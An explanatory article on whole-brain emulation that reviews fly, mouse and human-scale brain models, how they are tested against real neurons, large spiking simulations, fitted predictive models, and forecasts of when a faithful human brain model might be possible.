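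### Telling a fly from a controller

A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. Watching it walk wouldn't have shown them, but several other tests would help.

The easiest test is to replace the brain model. If a shuffled connectome, a random network or a three-line script produces the same behaviour, the behaviour doesn't depend on the fly's wiring. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon's brain model was. Shiu and colleagues' feeding circuit clearly passes this test. FlyGM passes in part, since shuffling its wiring made it perform worse but didn't stop it walking. Passing shows only that the wiring contributes something, because a model can pass even when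 many of its parts work wrongly, as FlyGM's glutamate neurons do.

A more demanding test is to silence a neuron in the model, record what changes, and then silence the same neuron in living flies. There is no reason to expect a decoder trained on healthy walking to fail in the same way as an injured fly, so a series of correct predictions would be hard to explain unless the model had much of the mechanism right. This is why the Shiu model's results on feeding are more convincing than any of the videos, even though the model doesn't simulate a body. The sphinx can't be tested this way, because its neurons don't correspond to any in a fly.

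Testing a fly model in new situations also helps show whether a trained controller is producing its behavior. The model should respond sensibly to a stimulus that nobody used in building it, much as a simulated worm should react properly to a poke, according to Asterisk. The *Beat Saber* fly failed a mild version of this test when the song changed. Where recordings exist, researchers can compare the activity of individual neurons in the model and a real fly, as well as the movement of the legs.

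Both full maps from 2026 include the brain and the nerve cord, so a model could now pass most of these tests with very little training outside the connectome. Builders would have to connect each motor neuron to the right muscle and each sensory neuron to the right sense. Brunton and colleagues consider this the most critical step, and thousands of those neurons still need to be accurately identified.

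## What have mouse-scale and human-scale models achieved?

Modellers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. A very different kind of model can predict fairly well how thousands of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex will respond to a new film. Neither approach has produced a model of a whole mammal brain that can predict what activating a chosen cell will do, as a model of the fly's feeding circuit did.

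To build a mechanistic model, researchers specify the neurons, the synapses and the rules they follow, then run the model to see whether realistic activity appears. A fitted model is an artificial neural network trained to predict recorded brain activity, and nothing in it has to correspond to a membrane or a synapse.

### Blue Brain's block of rat cortex

The Blue Brain Project was the most ambitious attempt to build a piece of mammalian brain from its parts. Henry Markram started it in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Its best-known result, published in *Cell* in 2015, is a model of a 0.29 cubic millimetre block of cortex from a two-week-old rat, taken from a region that processes touch. The model contains about 31,000 compartmental neurons and 37 million synapses.

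Nobody had a wiring map of this tissue, so the team inferred the connections from the shapes of the cells:

1. They recorded from neurons in slices of rat cortex and traced the shapes of about 1,000 of them.
2. They sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape, or 207 when they also counted electrical behaviour, and filled a virtual block with varied copies.
3. A program found every place where one cell's axon passed close enough to another cell's dendrite to touch it.
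4. Axons touch far more dendrites than they form synapses with, so the program discarded contacts until the number of synapses matched measurements from real tissue.

In the model, about 8 million of the 960 million possible ordered pairs of neurons (0.8%) are connected, with four or five synapses each on average. The model may have the right number of connections between two types of cell even if none of those connections existed in any rat. The strengths of the synapses were also mostly estimates. Laboratories had measured only a small share of the 3,025 possible pairings of the 55 cell types, so the team used general rules to fill in the rest.

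The simulated block still reproduced several experiments that the team hadn't tuned it to match. Its neurons fired together in bursts at the calcium level experimenters typically use for brain slices, and more independently at a lower level, closer to that in a living brain. As in living animals, some neurons closely followed their neighbours' activity while others fired independently of it. This is decent evidence that the broad statistics of a circuit's anatomy determine some broad features of its activity.

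It is much weaker evidence that the block worked as rat cortex does. The model left out glia, gap junctions, neuromodulators and plasticity. It also left out the cells outside the block, which form most of the synapses on a real neuron in a piece of cortex that small. Because the block wasn't part of a behaving animal, nobody could check whether it performed its function.

### The promise of a human brain

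Claims for Blue Brain went far beyond this result. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) reported that the project had accurately simulated a column of cortex in less than two years, and that the sceptics had mostly been proved wrong. Seven years later, the project's scientists called their published reconstruction a first draft.

In July 2009 Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that the human brain could be simulated within ten years (Genetic Literacy Project, *10 years ago, the Human Brain Project promised to simulate a human*, 2019). Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* described the same goal and compared the planned instrument to an extremely powerful flight simulator. In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion.

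Many neuroscientists objected to the project. According to Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures*, nearly 800 people signed an open letter in July 2014 that questioned its science, and a mediation committee called for a complete overhaul the following March. The Scientist's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project* quotes Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist then at University College London, who said it was "crazy, quite frankly" to think that anyone knew enough to decide what to simulate. It also quotes Markram, who replied that the opposition was premature and that the signatories were reluctant to accept a new way of doing neuroscience.

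Markram argued for going ahead on the grounds that building something from scratch is the best way to find out how it works. This is partly right, since the attempt forced the team to list what nobody had measured. But builders can learn from a failed model only if they can work out which part is wrong, and that is very hard when they have estimated thousands of parameters. They also need to know what would count as success. When asked how a modeller could find the right amount of random variation for a simulated organism, a junior neuroscientist at Blue Brain told Scientific American that "we can never know". That seems too pessimistic, because repeated recordings can measure variation, but no such recordings covered every cell in the block.

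The Human Brain Project replaced its leadership in 2015 and shifted towards shared brain atlases, databases and computing services, which continue under the name EBRAINS. It ended in September 2023, having spent about €600 million without simulating a human brain. Blue Brain carried on separately. *Scientists spent 300 million simulating brains* reports that its Swiss federal funding ended in December 2024, after 300 million Swiss francs over 20 years. A non-profit successor, the Open Brain Institute, released 18 million lines of Blue Brain's code in March 2025.

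The projects left useful tools, but critics were right to doubt the promise of a faithful model of the human brain by 2019. Better funding or management could hardly have delivered one, because nobody had the data to build it.

### A patch of mouse visual cortex

The Allen Institute in Seattle built a smaller model and tested it more directly. It represents the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and has 230,000 neurons, or about 0.3% of the mouse brain. *Bio-realistic multiscale modeling of cortical circuits* lists the measurements used to build it, including the shapes and electrical properties of each cell type, the chance that one type connects to another, and the strengths, delays and positions on the dendrites of those connections. A separate part of the model turns images into the signals that reach the cortex.

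Researchers can therefore give the model the same visual patterns they show a living mouse, which makes the comparison with recordings much more demanding than it was for Blue Brain's block. The model matches the recordings on several measures, including how often neurons fire and how selectively they respond to movement in one direction.

In 2020, Billeh and colleagues described two versions of the model with the same wiring, one with compartmental neurons and one with point neurons. Both produced similar distributions of firing rates, so detailed dendrites apparently weren't needed for that result, though they might matter for others. The researchers had also adjusted synaptic strengths to match recordings, so part of the agreement comes from fitting.

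In May 2026, the Allen Institute still cited this model as its example of what researchers had achieved in mice, for which models cover only certain brain regions.

### The largest simulations

Other groups have aimed to build large networks. The table compares these networks, and the last column shows how many seconds a computer takes to simulate one second of activity.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of connections | Seconds per simulated second |
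|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | About 9 million | 26 billion | Compartmental | Atlases of mouse cells and pathways | 32 |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | Anatomical data and statistical rules | 15 |
| Fudan University's Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 48 trillion | Point | Human MRI scans and statistical rules | Roughly 65 to 120 |
| Test network on Leonardo, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Point | Random | Not a brain model |
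| Planned network for JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Random | Estimated, not run |

The mouse cortex simulation is the most biologically detailed of these. Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues, from Japanese institutions and the Allen Institute, presented it in November 2025. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and, according to Liarokapis (2025), in *Simulation of How Brain Works*, was only about 32 times slower than a living mouse. ICT&health's *Supercomputing brings neuroscience into a new era* says the data on cells and connections came from two Allen Institute databases. One of these, the Connectivity Atlas, shows which regions send axons to which others but not which individual cells connect, so the modellers needed rules to place the 26 billion synapses.

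The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes ions flowing and voltages fluctuating in the many compartments of each cell in the model. But the model simulates a resting cortex, which gives researchers few chances to check whether the circuits do anything useful. The institute's Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire that simulations at the scale of a monkey brain now looked technically feasible, but that making them realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

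### Eighty-six billion simple neurons

The Digital Brain, from Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University, has 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, matching the human brain's count, and ran on 14,012 GPUs. Each neuron has about 560 synapses on average, fewer than the estimated 1,000 to 12,000 in a real brain. The group used MRI scans to set the amount of tissue in each region and the main pathways between regions, and a program to generate the individual connections.

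To compare the model's activity with fMRI recordings, the group converted the simulated spikes into the blood-oxygen signal that a scanner would measure. They then used data assimilation, a method also used in weather forecasting, which repeatedly compares the simulated signal with the real one and adjusts the model's hidden parameters to reduce the difference. After this, the simulated signals correlated strongly with those of a resting human brain, and the group also reproduced some responses in a visual task.

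This does compare the model with a human brain, but the model could easily match the recording without reproducing the brain's neural activity. The method uses the recording to correct the model, so a close match is partly a result of that correction. Each point in an fMRI image also averages over tens of thousands of neurons, so a huge number of different spike patterns would produce the same image.

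*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Digital Brain simulation doesn't store information about individual synapses. This saves computer memory, but it means the model can't give each synapse its own learned strength, and a person's memories presumably lie in those strengths.

### What happened on JUPITER

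Golosio and colleagues want to simulate networks the size of the human cortex while still representing individual synapses. In their study, they estimate that a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections would fit on JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, by Tangermann, overstates this result by saying that the team had demonstrated such a network running on JUPITER.

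The largest network the researchers ran had 230 million neurons and used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose rules prevented larger runs. To study larger networks, they used four GPUs at a time. Each GPU built its share of a much larger network as though the GPUs for the rest were present, and the researchers measured the time and memory this took. They did not simulate any spikes in these partial networks. They calculated that the whole of Leonardo could hold about 10% of the connections in the human cortex, and that JUPITER could hold a network of roughly the cortex's full size.

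They also simulated a more realistic model of 32 areas in a macaque monkey's visual cortex, each represented by one square millimetre of tissue. Their main advance was cutting the time needed to set up the network from 686 seconds to 56. They checked the new program by comparing the statistics of its spikes with those from the previous version, which was the right way to test new software but didn't provide any new evidence about monkeys' brains.

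*CerebroSim* (2026) describes a whole-brain simulator that may have set another size record, at a scale of 100 trillion synapses on the supercomputer LineShine.

### Why neuron counts are a test of machines

A modeller can make a random network larger without learning anything about the brain. In the Leonardo test, a setting called "scale" controls how many neurons each GPU holds. At a scale of 1, each GPU holds 11,250 neurons. The largest run used a scale of 20, which put 225,000 neurons on each GPU and 230 million across all 1,024. The network has only two kinds of neuron, excitatory and inhibitory, and each neuron receives 11,250 synapses from cells that the program picks at random. Raising the scale to 40 would double the size of the network without adding any information about biology.

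A random network is a good test of the load that a brain-sized model puts on a computer's memory and on the links between its chips. It produces similar traffic, or heavier traffic because real neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. Machines and software have improved a great deal by this measure. In 2013, Japan's K computer needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of a random network with 1.7 billion neurons. Fudan's model had 50 times as many neurons and needed a minute or two for each simulated second.

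The software generates a new network before each run and isn't yet designed to use a real brain's wiring. Golosio and colleagues list loading a complete connectome from a file as future work.

Larger models have one scientific advantage, which is that they can give each neuron a realistic number of inputs. A cortical neuron receives around 10,000 synapses, and a model with only 1,000 neurons can't supply that many from different cells. Its builders have to give each neuron fewer, stronger inputs, which changes how closely the neurons' activity is correlated. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, says it is now clear that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". This is a good reason to simulate a whole cortical area at its natural density, but a weaker one to simulate 20 billion neurons with made-up connections, because nobody could tell whether a new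 behaviour at that size came from the brain's organisation or from the random wiring.

Tangermann quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex as saying that researchers may manage simulations "of the size of a brain" but not simulations of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly describe the human-scale runs as feasibility studies with simplified biophysics.

### A network trained on mouse vision

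Fitted models have made more progress on predicting what real neurons do. The leading example is a "foundation model" of the mouse visual cortex from the MICrONS project, which Wang, Fahey and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2025. A foundation model is a large network trained once on broad data and then adapted to particular cases.

The researchers used calcium imaging to record about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. They trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's gaze direction, running speed and pupil size. Most of the network is a shared core that turns video into a large set of visual features. A small part for each neuron specifies which features drive that neuron and where in the picture it responds to them.

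To add a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and fitted only the remaining parts. This took much less recording than training a new model, which suggests that the core had learned something general about mouse vision.

The new model's score is its correlation with the recordings divided by the highest correlation possible given the neurons' own variability. It scored 25% to 46% higher than the previous best model of its kind, but still below the maximum.

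More impressively, the model predicted responses to moving noise patterns, flashing spots and drifting dots after training only on natural videos. Models that memorise the statistics of their training data usually fail on unfamiliar images like these, as the *Beat Saber* fly did when the song changed. But every test involved a mouse looking at a screen with its head held still, and the model cannot predict what the same neurons do when the mouse hears a sound.

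In an earlier test of a similar model, Walker and colleagues (2019) fitted a network to neurons in mouse visual cortex and used it to design the image that should excite each neuron most. When shown to the same mice, these images drove the neurons more strongly than the striped patterns that textbooks associate with these cells, so the model had captured something about the neurons that researchers had missed.

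### From responses to anatomy

Wang, Fahey and colleagues also applied their model to the mouse whose cortex the MICrONS project had mapped. For each neuron, the fitted model contains a list of numbers describing what the neuron responds to. A simple program given only those numbers could predict the neuron's anatomical type better than chance, along with some features of its dendrites.

In a companion study, Ding and colleagues used the model fitted to neural activity to look for wiring rules. They found that neurons responding to similar visual features are more likely to be connected, even after allowing for how close their axons and dendrites are. A mechanistic model of the cortex ought to include this rule, but Blue Brain's method couldn't have reproduced it, because it found contacts between cells and discarded the excess, and didn't use information about what each cell responded to.

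Although the network can predict cell types, it is not a mechanistic model. Its units don't represent cells, and engineers chose its architecture because it trains well. It can predict that a neuron will respond to leftward movement without modeling any of the synapses that cause the response.

### Predicting human brain scans

Human versions of these models predict fMRI signals, because nobody can record tens of thousands of single neurons in a person. In a typical model, existing AI systems convert a film's pictures, sound and dialogue into lists of numbers, and a further network learns how those numbers relate to the signal in each part of a viewer's brain.

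The 2025 Algonauts competition tested how accurately models can predict human brain activity. Teams received dozens of hours of brain scans from each of four people watching films and the television series *Friends*, and had to predict the activity of 1,000 brain regions. Meta's model, TRIBE, won. On films unlike those in the training data, its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.21 with the measured signal, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation. Scanner noise and stray thoughts make some of that variation impossible to predict, so TRIBE captured a larger share of the predictable part. It did far better in regions that process sights and sounds than in many others.

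Meta released a successor, TRIBE v2, in March 2026 (Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2*). Other organisations have started similar work. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the expectation that brain models, like language models, will keep improving with more data.

Neuroscientists disagree about what they would learn if this worked. In November 2026, Brunton, one of the creators of the digital sphinx, and Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too. The mouse results suggest that a predictive model can help, but researchers could compare that model with the wiring of the same neurons. No such wiring map exists for the people who were scanned while watching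 *Friends*.

### Stanford's Digital Brain Project

Stanford University's Digital Brain Project, the largest new effort of this kind, began on 2 November 2026. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, an average of 140 hours each, and train a foundation model on the data. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, and that Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount. On 11 November, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

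The project will combine high-field fMRI, which can locate activity to within about a millimetre but is slow, with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which can time activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. MEG uses a wearable helmet to detect the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce. In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, people will watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced.

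Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes a "super-resolution" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model that has to match the precise locations from fMRI, the precise timing from MEG and the person's behaviour at once might reveal brain activity in more detail than any of these measurements, and perhaps in detail comparable to recordings from inside the skull.

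This could work up to a point. Suppose one cubic millimetre of cortex contains two groups of neurons, and one group responds 50 ms before the other. fMRI would blur them together, but MEG might separate them by their timing. But if both groups respond at the same moment and produce similar magnetic fields, neither scan can separate them, and more hours of scanning won't help. The model's output for each group would then be a guess based on patterns learned from other data. The model also has to combine responses from scans done one after the other, and by the second scan the person may be more tired or already familiar with the scene.

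The hypothesis is at least testable. Researchers could ask patients with brain electrodes implanted for medical reasons to perform the same tasks, then check whether the model predicts the recordings. The project's published plan already includes tests on conditions left out of training, on other groups' data and against simpler models. That is a better basis for judging success than the Human Brain Project had at its launch.

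The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful. Its clinical aims look especially difficult. Daniel Yamins, one of the project's leaders, wants to know where a doctor should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. Scans of people watching and describing scenes show which regions are active together, but, as with the two neurons that always fired together, they may not show which region drives the other. For that, the team would probably need recordings of how the brain responds to direct stimulation.

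### Drugs, injuries, new sights and learning

The two kinds of model are useful for different questions.

| Question | Mechanistic model | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| How will neurons respond to a new film? | Matches some general features in early vision | Often accurate if the recordings covered similar senses and conditions |
| What will a drug do? | Can test it if the model includes the drug's target | Needs recordings from brains exposed to similar drugs |
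| What happens if some cells die? | Can remove the cells and run the model again | Needs data on damage, or parts that correspond to real cells |
| How will learning change the brain? | Needs the right plasticity rules | Needs recordings made before and after learning |

To simulate a drug that blocks half of a neuron's sodium channels, a modeller can halve one parameter in each affected cell of a compartmental model. Blue Brain's team did something similar in its calcium experiment, changing the chemistry around the simulated cells and observing how their activity changed. The accuracy of the result still depends on the other parameters, as the many model versions of the lobster's rhythm suggest. A fitted model of mouse vision has no sodium channels to block, so its developers would have to record from mice on the drug and add the dose as another input. The model might then predict the effects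 of doses between those tested, but there would be no reason to trust its predictions for a drug with a different target.

Human brain models have come closest to medical use in epilepsy surgery. Doctors sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing the tissue where seizures start. With support from the Human Brain Project, Viktor Jirsa and colleagues built a "virtual epileptic patient", a model of an individual patient's brain. An MRI scan gives the connections between regions, a few equations describe the average activity of each region, and recordings from the patient's brain help to set the parameters. The surgeon can then remove a region from the model and see whether simulated seizures still spread. The model combines mechanisms with fitting to data, and is far less detailed than a model of single neurons. French hospitals set up a trial with several hundred patients to test whether it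 improves surgery, which is a far more useful way to judge the model than counting its neurons.

Learning is difficult to model with either large simulations or fitted networks. Most of the large simulations keep their synapses fixed, and adding plasticity would require learning rules that nobody has established for the human brain. A fitted network changes its weights during training, but those changes follow an engineer's procedure for reducing errors and don't represent what happens in a mouse's brain as the mouse gets used to a film.

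Modellers could combine the strengths of both approaches by training a network whose connections come from a real wiring map, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for fly vision. The MICrONS mouse is the obvious choice for trying this in a mammal, because its data include recordings and images of the same tissue, but people need to proofread more of its neurons first.

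## When might a faithful human brain model be possible?

Recent forecasts for a faithful human brain model range from the late 2040s to well into the next century. The earlier dates come mostly from people who work on brain emulation, and the later ones from neuroscientists in general. These forecasts depend on how fast researchers can collect biological data, which past forecasters misjudged most.

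### The dates given in 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap also extended past trends in computer prices to estimate the first year when $1 million would buy the processing power needed for each level of detail. Processing power per dollar had been rising tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers, so the roadmap gives two dates for each level. A $1 billion project could start 11 or 19 years sooner, depending on the trend.

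| Level of detail | FLOP/s | With $1 million | With $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 | 2008 or 2023 |
| Compartments and ion channels | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 | 2022 or 2049 |
| Metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 | 2033 or 2068 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 | 2100 or 2182 |

The slower trend has been more accurate. By Carlsmith's figures, a billion dollars in 2020 would have bought 100,000 V100 chips with a combined peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times what the roadmap required for a spiking network. But a million dollars would have bought only 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the faster trend predicted for 2019. The faster trend's date of 2022 for a $1 billion compartmental model was also far too early, since all the world's AI hardware now has a peak of only about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

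So the hardware for a spiking model did arrive in the 2020s, but the data did not. Sandberg and Bostrom knew that working out neurons' properties from scans would take a dedicated research effort, but they expected the main limits to be computing power and money for scanning facilities. They saw no obstacle to trying to model an invertebrate immediately. Eighteen years later, a laptop can run an insect-sized network, but nobody has a faithful model of a worm. Carboncopies, a non-profit that maintains its own roadmap, calls the progress in mapping brain structure extraordinary but says high-resolution recordings from living brains are still difficult to collect.

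Markram's 2009 claim that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years proved wrong for the same reason. Fudan University's network reached 86 billion neurons five years after his deadline, but a program had to make up the individual connections.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that if compartmental models are detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. This was their roadmap's main conclusion, and it could still prove right.

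### Adding the neuroscience to the forecast

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the requirements that the 2008 dates left out. An emulation needs hardware, a scanning method and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, so it arrives when the last of these does:

arrival year = the latest of (hardware year, scanning year, neuroscience year)

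A faithful brain model would become possible only once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. If hardware were ready in 2035, scanning in 2045 and neuroscience in 2070, the model would be possible in 2070. Sandberg drew the three years at random 100,000 times. He assumed that serious scanning research would start within 30 years and then take about ten years, give or take ten. He gave the neuroscience date a much wider spread, of 30 years, because he considered it the hardest to estimate.

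Half the successful runs produced an emulation by 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% produced one before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be ready in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When Sandberg used an older set of computer prices, neuroscience was last in 51% and hardware in 32%, but the median date moved by only five years.

Sandberg warned that the results mostly reflect his own guesses. The model also assumes that the neuroscience problem can be solved. Hardware now looks less likely to be the last requirement met, at least for models with simple neurons, so the estimated date depends even more on the guess about neuroscience.

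### What forecasters expect now

The survey *What are memories made of?* asked 312 neuroscientists when someone would first emulate the whole brain of a worm, a mouse and a human. For each species, they gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident it would happen. The table compares their median answers with Schons's forecasts.

| | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
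| Schons, optimistic | Fly or young fish in 3–8 years | Mid-2030s | Late 2040s |
| Schons, conservative | No separate estimate | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
| Neuroscientists, 50% confident | Worm by 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| Neuroscientists, 10% and 90% confident | Worm by 2035 and 2055 | 2045 and 2095 | 2075 and 2200 |

Part of the gap may come from different goals. Schons is forecasting a generic brain model, not a copy of an individual. The survey was about whether scientists could recover memories from preserved brains, so many respondents probably had a harder goal in mind. People who choose to work on emulation are also likely to be more hopeful about it than other neuroscientists.

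Schons's optimistic date for a mouse emulation is early even by the emulation field's standards. Randal Koene, the chairman of Carboncopies, told Tech Brew (2019) that he would be astonished to see even a simple mouse upload within 20 years, but equally astonished if nobody emulated a human brain in the next century.

In May 2026, the Allen Institute gave dates similar to Schons's, with a fly or zebrafish model in three to eight years and a human one "likely a few decades away". The two forecasts aren't independent, because the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 emulation report that Schons led. Forrest Collman, also of the institute, told the Science Museum that most scientists don't think mapping a whole human brain synapse by synapse is practical any time soon. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) didn't expect whole brain emulations soon either, and one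 pointed to the Human Brain Project's unmet goals.

### Small animals first

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that models of animals with under a million neurons could be built within the decade for the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons sets out the stages that would follow, the first three of which could overlap.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful model of a fly or young fish | 3–8 years | About $100 million |
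| Tracing neurons without human proofreading | 3–5 years | $5–50 million |
| Testing whether structure predicts activity | 2–10 years | $50–100 million |
| First mouse model | Done in the 2030s | About $1 billion |
| First human model | Done by the late 2040s | Tens of billions |

Researchers would start with these small animals because they may soon be able to record nearly every neuron in them. They could then withhold some of the data and see how much worse the model becomes, which would show which data they could do without in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend developing cheaper mapping and better computing methods for mammals at the same time.

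The $100 million estimate for the first stage is probably too low. It covers 50 recorded and mapped animals ($75 million) and a virtual body, but Schons had no basis for estimating the cost of the extra experiments on plasticity and interacting neuromodulators. Schons lists both as things a faithful model needs.

The third stage is the most uncertain. Schons thinks recording technology could take 20 to 50 years to cover a whole mouse brain, so a mouse model in the 2030s would have to predict most neurons' activity from preserved tissue. The link between a synapse's size and its strength is some early evidence that such predictions may be possible.

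Schons proposes recording two cubic millimetres of each mouse's brain for ten hours and then mapping the same tissue. One cubic millimetre would come from the same place in several mice, to show how individuals differ, and the other from a different place each time. Each mouse would provide 20 "mm³-hours" of data. Schons doesn't know whether a useful model would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these, or 5, 50 or 500 mice. At the $0.5 to $5 million per cubic millimetre that Schons hopes for, 5 mice would cost $5–50 million, but 500 would cost $500 million to $5 billion, which could exceed the budget for the entire mouse model.

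The human stage would need far more funding than basic neuroscience receives now. The State of Brain Emulation Report puts worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year, and Schons's guide implies about $0.8 billion. At those rates, $20 billion equals 25 to 40 years of spending.

### A schedule for one mouse

A simple schedule shows which steps hold up a mouse model. The mapping times come from E11 Bio (2024), which adapted them from Wellcome's report: five years for imaging, two for aligning the images and tracing cells, and 7 to 15 for proofreading. The schedule makes four assumptions:

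- Proofreading takes 11 years, the middle of that range.
- The mapping steps happen one after another.
- The structure-to-activity study takes 2 to 10 years and runs alongside the mapping.
- Fitting the model and testing it against living mice takes three more years. This figure is only a guess.

| Years for each step | 2023 methods | Proofreading 84 times faster | All mapping software instant |
|---|---|---|---|
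| Imaging | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Alignment and tracing | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Proofreading | 11 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Structure-to-activity study | 2–10 | 2–10 | 2–10 |
| Fitting and testing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 10–13 | 8–13 |

With 2023 methods, proofreading takes longest. Schons estimates from Google's PATHFINDER results that proofreading could become 84 times faster, which would cut it to about seven weeks with the same workforce of roughly 9,000 people. A more realistic team of 600 would need two years. The longest step would then be either imaging or the structure-to-activity study, which both depend on laboratory work. Making the rest of the mapping software instant would save at most another two years, and would save no time if the structure-to-activity study took ten years.

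More microscopes would shorten the imaging, and adding them mainly requires money. But the five-year figure already assumes microscopes hundreds of times faster than those that imaged the male fly.

The schedule also leaves out the small-animal stage. If that stage began in 2027 and the mouse project waited for it to finish, the mouse model would be finished between 2040 and 2048, even with faster proofreading. Meeting Schons's mid-2030s date would require overlapping the stages or much faster imaging.

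Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is far more optimistic. Gizmodo reports that Eon expects to simulate a mouse's whole connectome within two years. According to Eon's *Upload the Human*, the company has scanned 1.35 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and now scans about one cubic millimetre a month. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so at that rate the scan would take 42 years. To finish in two years, Eon would have to scan 21 times faster from the first day, with no time left for proofreading. Eon says its scanning is speeding up, but the 10 to 15 years that MIT's McGovern Institute quotes for a mouse map seems much more plausible.

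### How much time could AI save?

AI has mainly sped up the work done on computers. Faster proofreading is the biggest gain so far, and building software around a finished map has also become quick. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) that Google spent ten years mapping the fly's brain, and that a master's student using GPT-6 then took two days to get a virtual fly flying in *Minecraft*. The game doesn't test whether the model's neurons behave like a real fly's, and checking that still requires experiments.

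AI can now run some experiments as well. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026) describes how Exin, a San Francisco start-up, connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to a live mouse for three nights. Claude received the mouse's EEG, muscle signals and movements, and chose what to show on four screens and what sounds to play, within safety limits. It predicted the mouse's response before each trial, then used the result to update its model. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night alone.

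Its predictions improved every night, although Exin's chief executive said that predicting single responses and handling new stimuli were still very hard. Choosing each trial based on the last one could make experiments much more informative. But the AI still has to wait for the mouse to respond, and even over a 12-hour night, 2,185 trials is only one every 20 seconds. EEG also combines the signals of many neurons, so more nights of this wouldn't produce a model of individual cells.

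Data collection from people is slower still. The Transmitter reports that Stanford's Digital Brain Project expects its scanning to take five years. More scanners and volunteers would shorten that time, but instant analysis would barely change it. AI also can't remove the ethical limits on altering or opening healthy people's brains.

Schons therefore doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up individual steps. The work has dozens of steps that depend on each other, and chemistry limits how fast many of them can go. Some laboratory techniques also take years of practice to learn. A discovery could add work too, such as finding that modellers need hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron.

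Others expect a much larger effect once AI surpasses human scientists. A 2026 essay on brain emulation and the transition to advanced AI estimates that such AI, with about $10 billion of equipment, could produce a human emulation in as little as six months, though more than a year is more likely. Most of that time would be spent on laboratory work. Preparing the tissue takes weeks, and neurons grown in a dish need months to mature before anyone can measure how they learn. Scanning a human brain within a year would take around 16,000 microscopes. The team would also have to succeed with a mouse first, because the scan destroys the brain and any molecule they forgot to label could not be labeled afterward.

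Both sides accept that laboratory work sets a minimum time, but they disagree about how much of it AI could make unnecessary or run in parallel. Highly capable AI could plausibly bring a human model forward by decades, especially if it could design better experiments and secure funding for them. A six-month timeline is much harder to believe, because almost everything would have to work the first time, and researchers haven't yet emulated even a worm's nervous system. Some tests also can't be rushed. To check that a model's memories change over a year as a mouse's do, researchers need a year of data from living mice.
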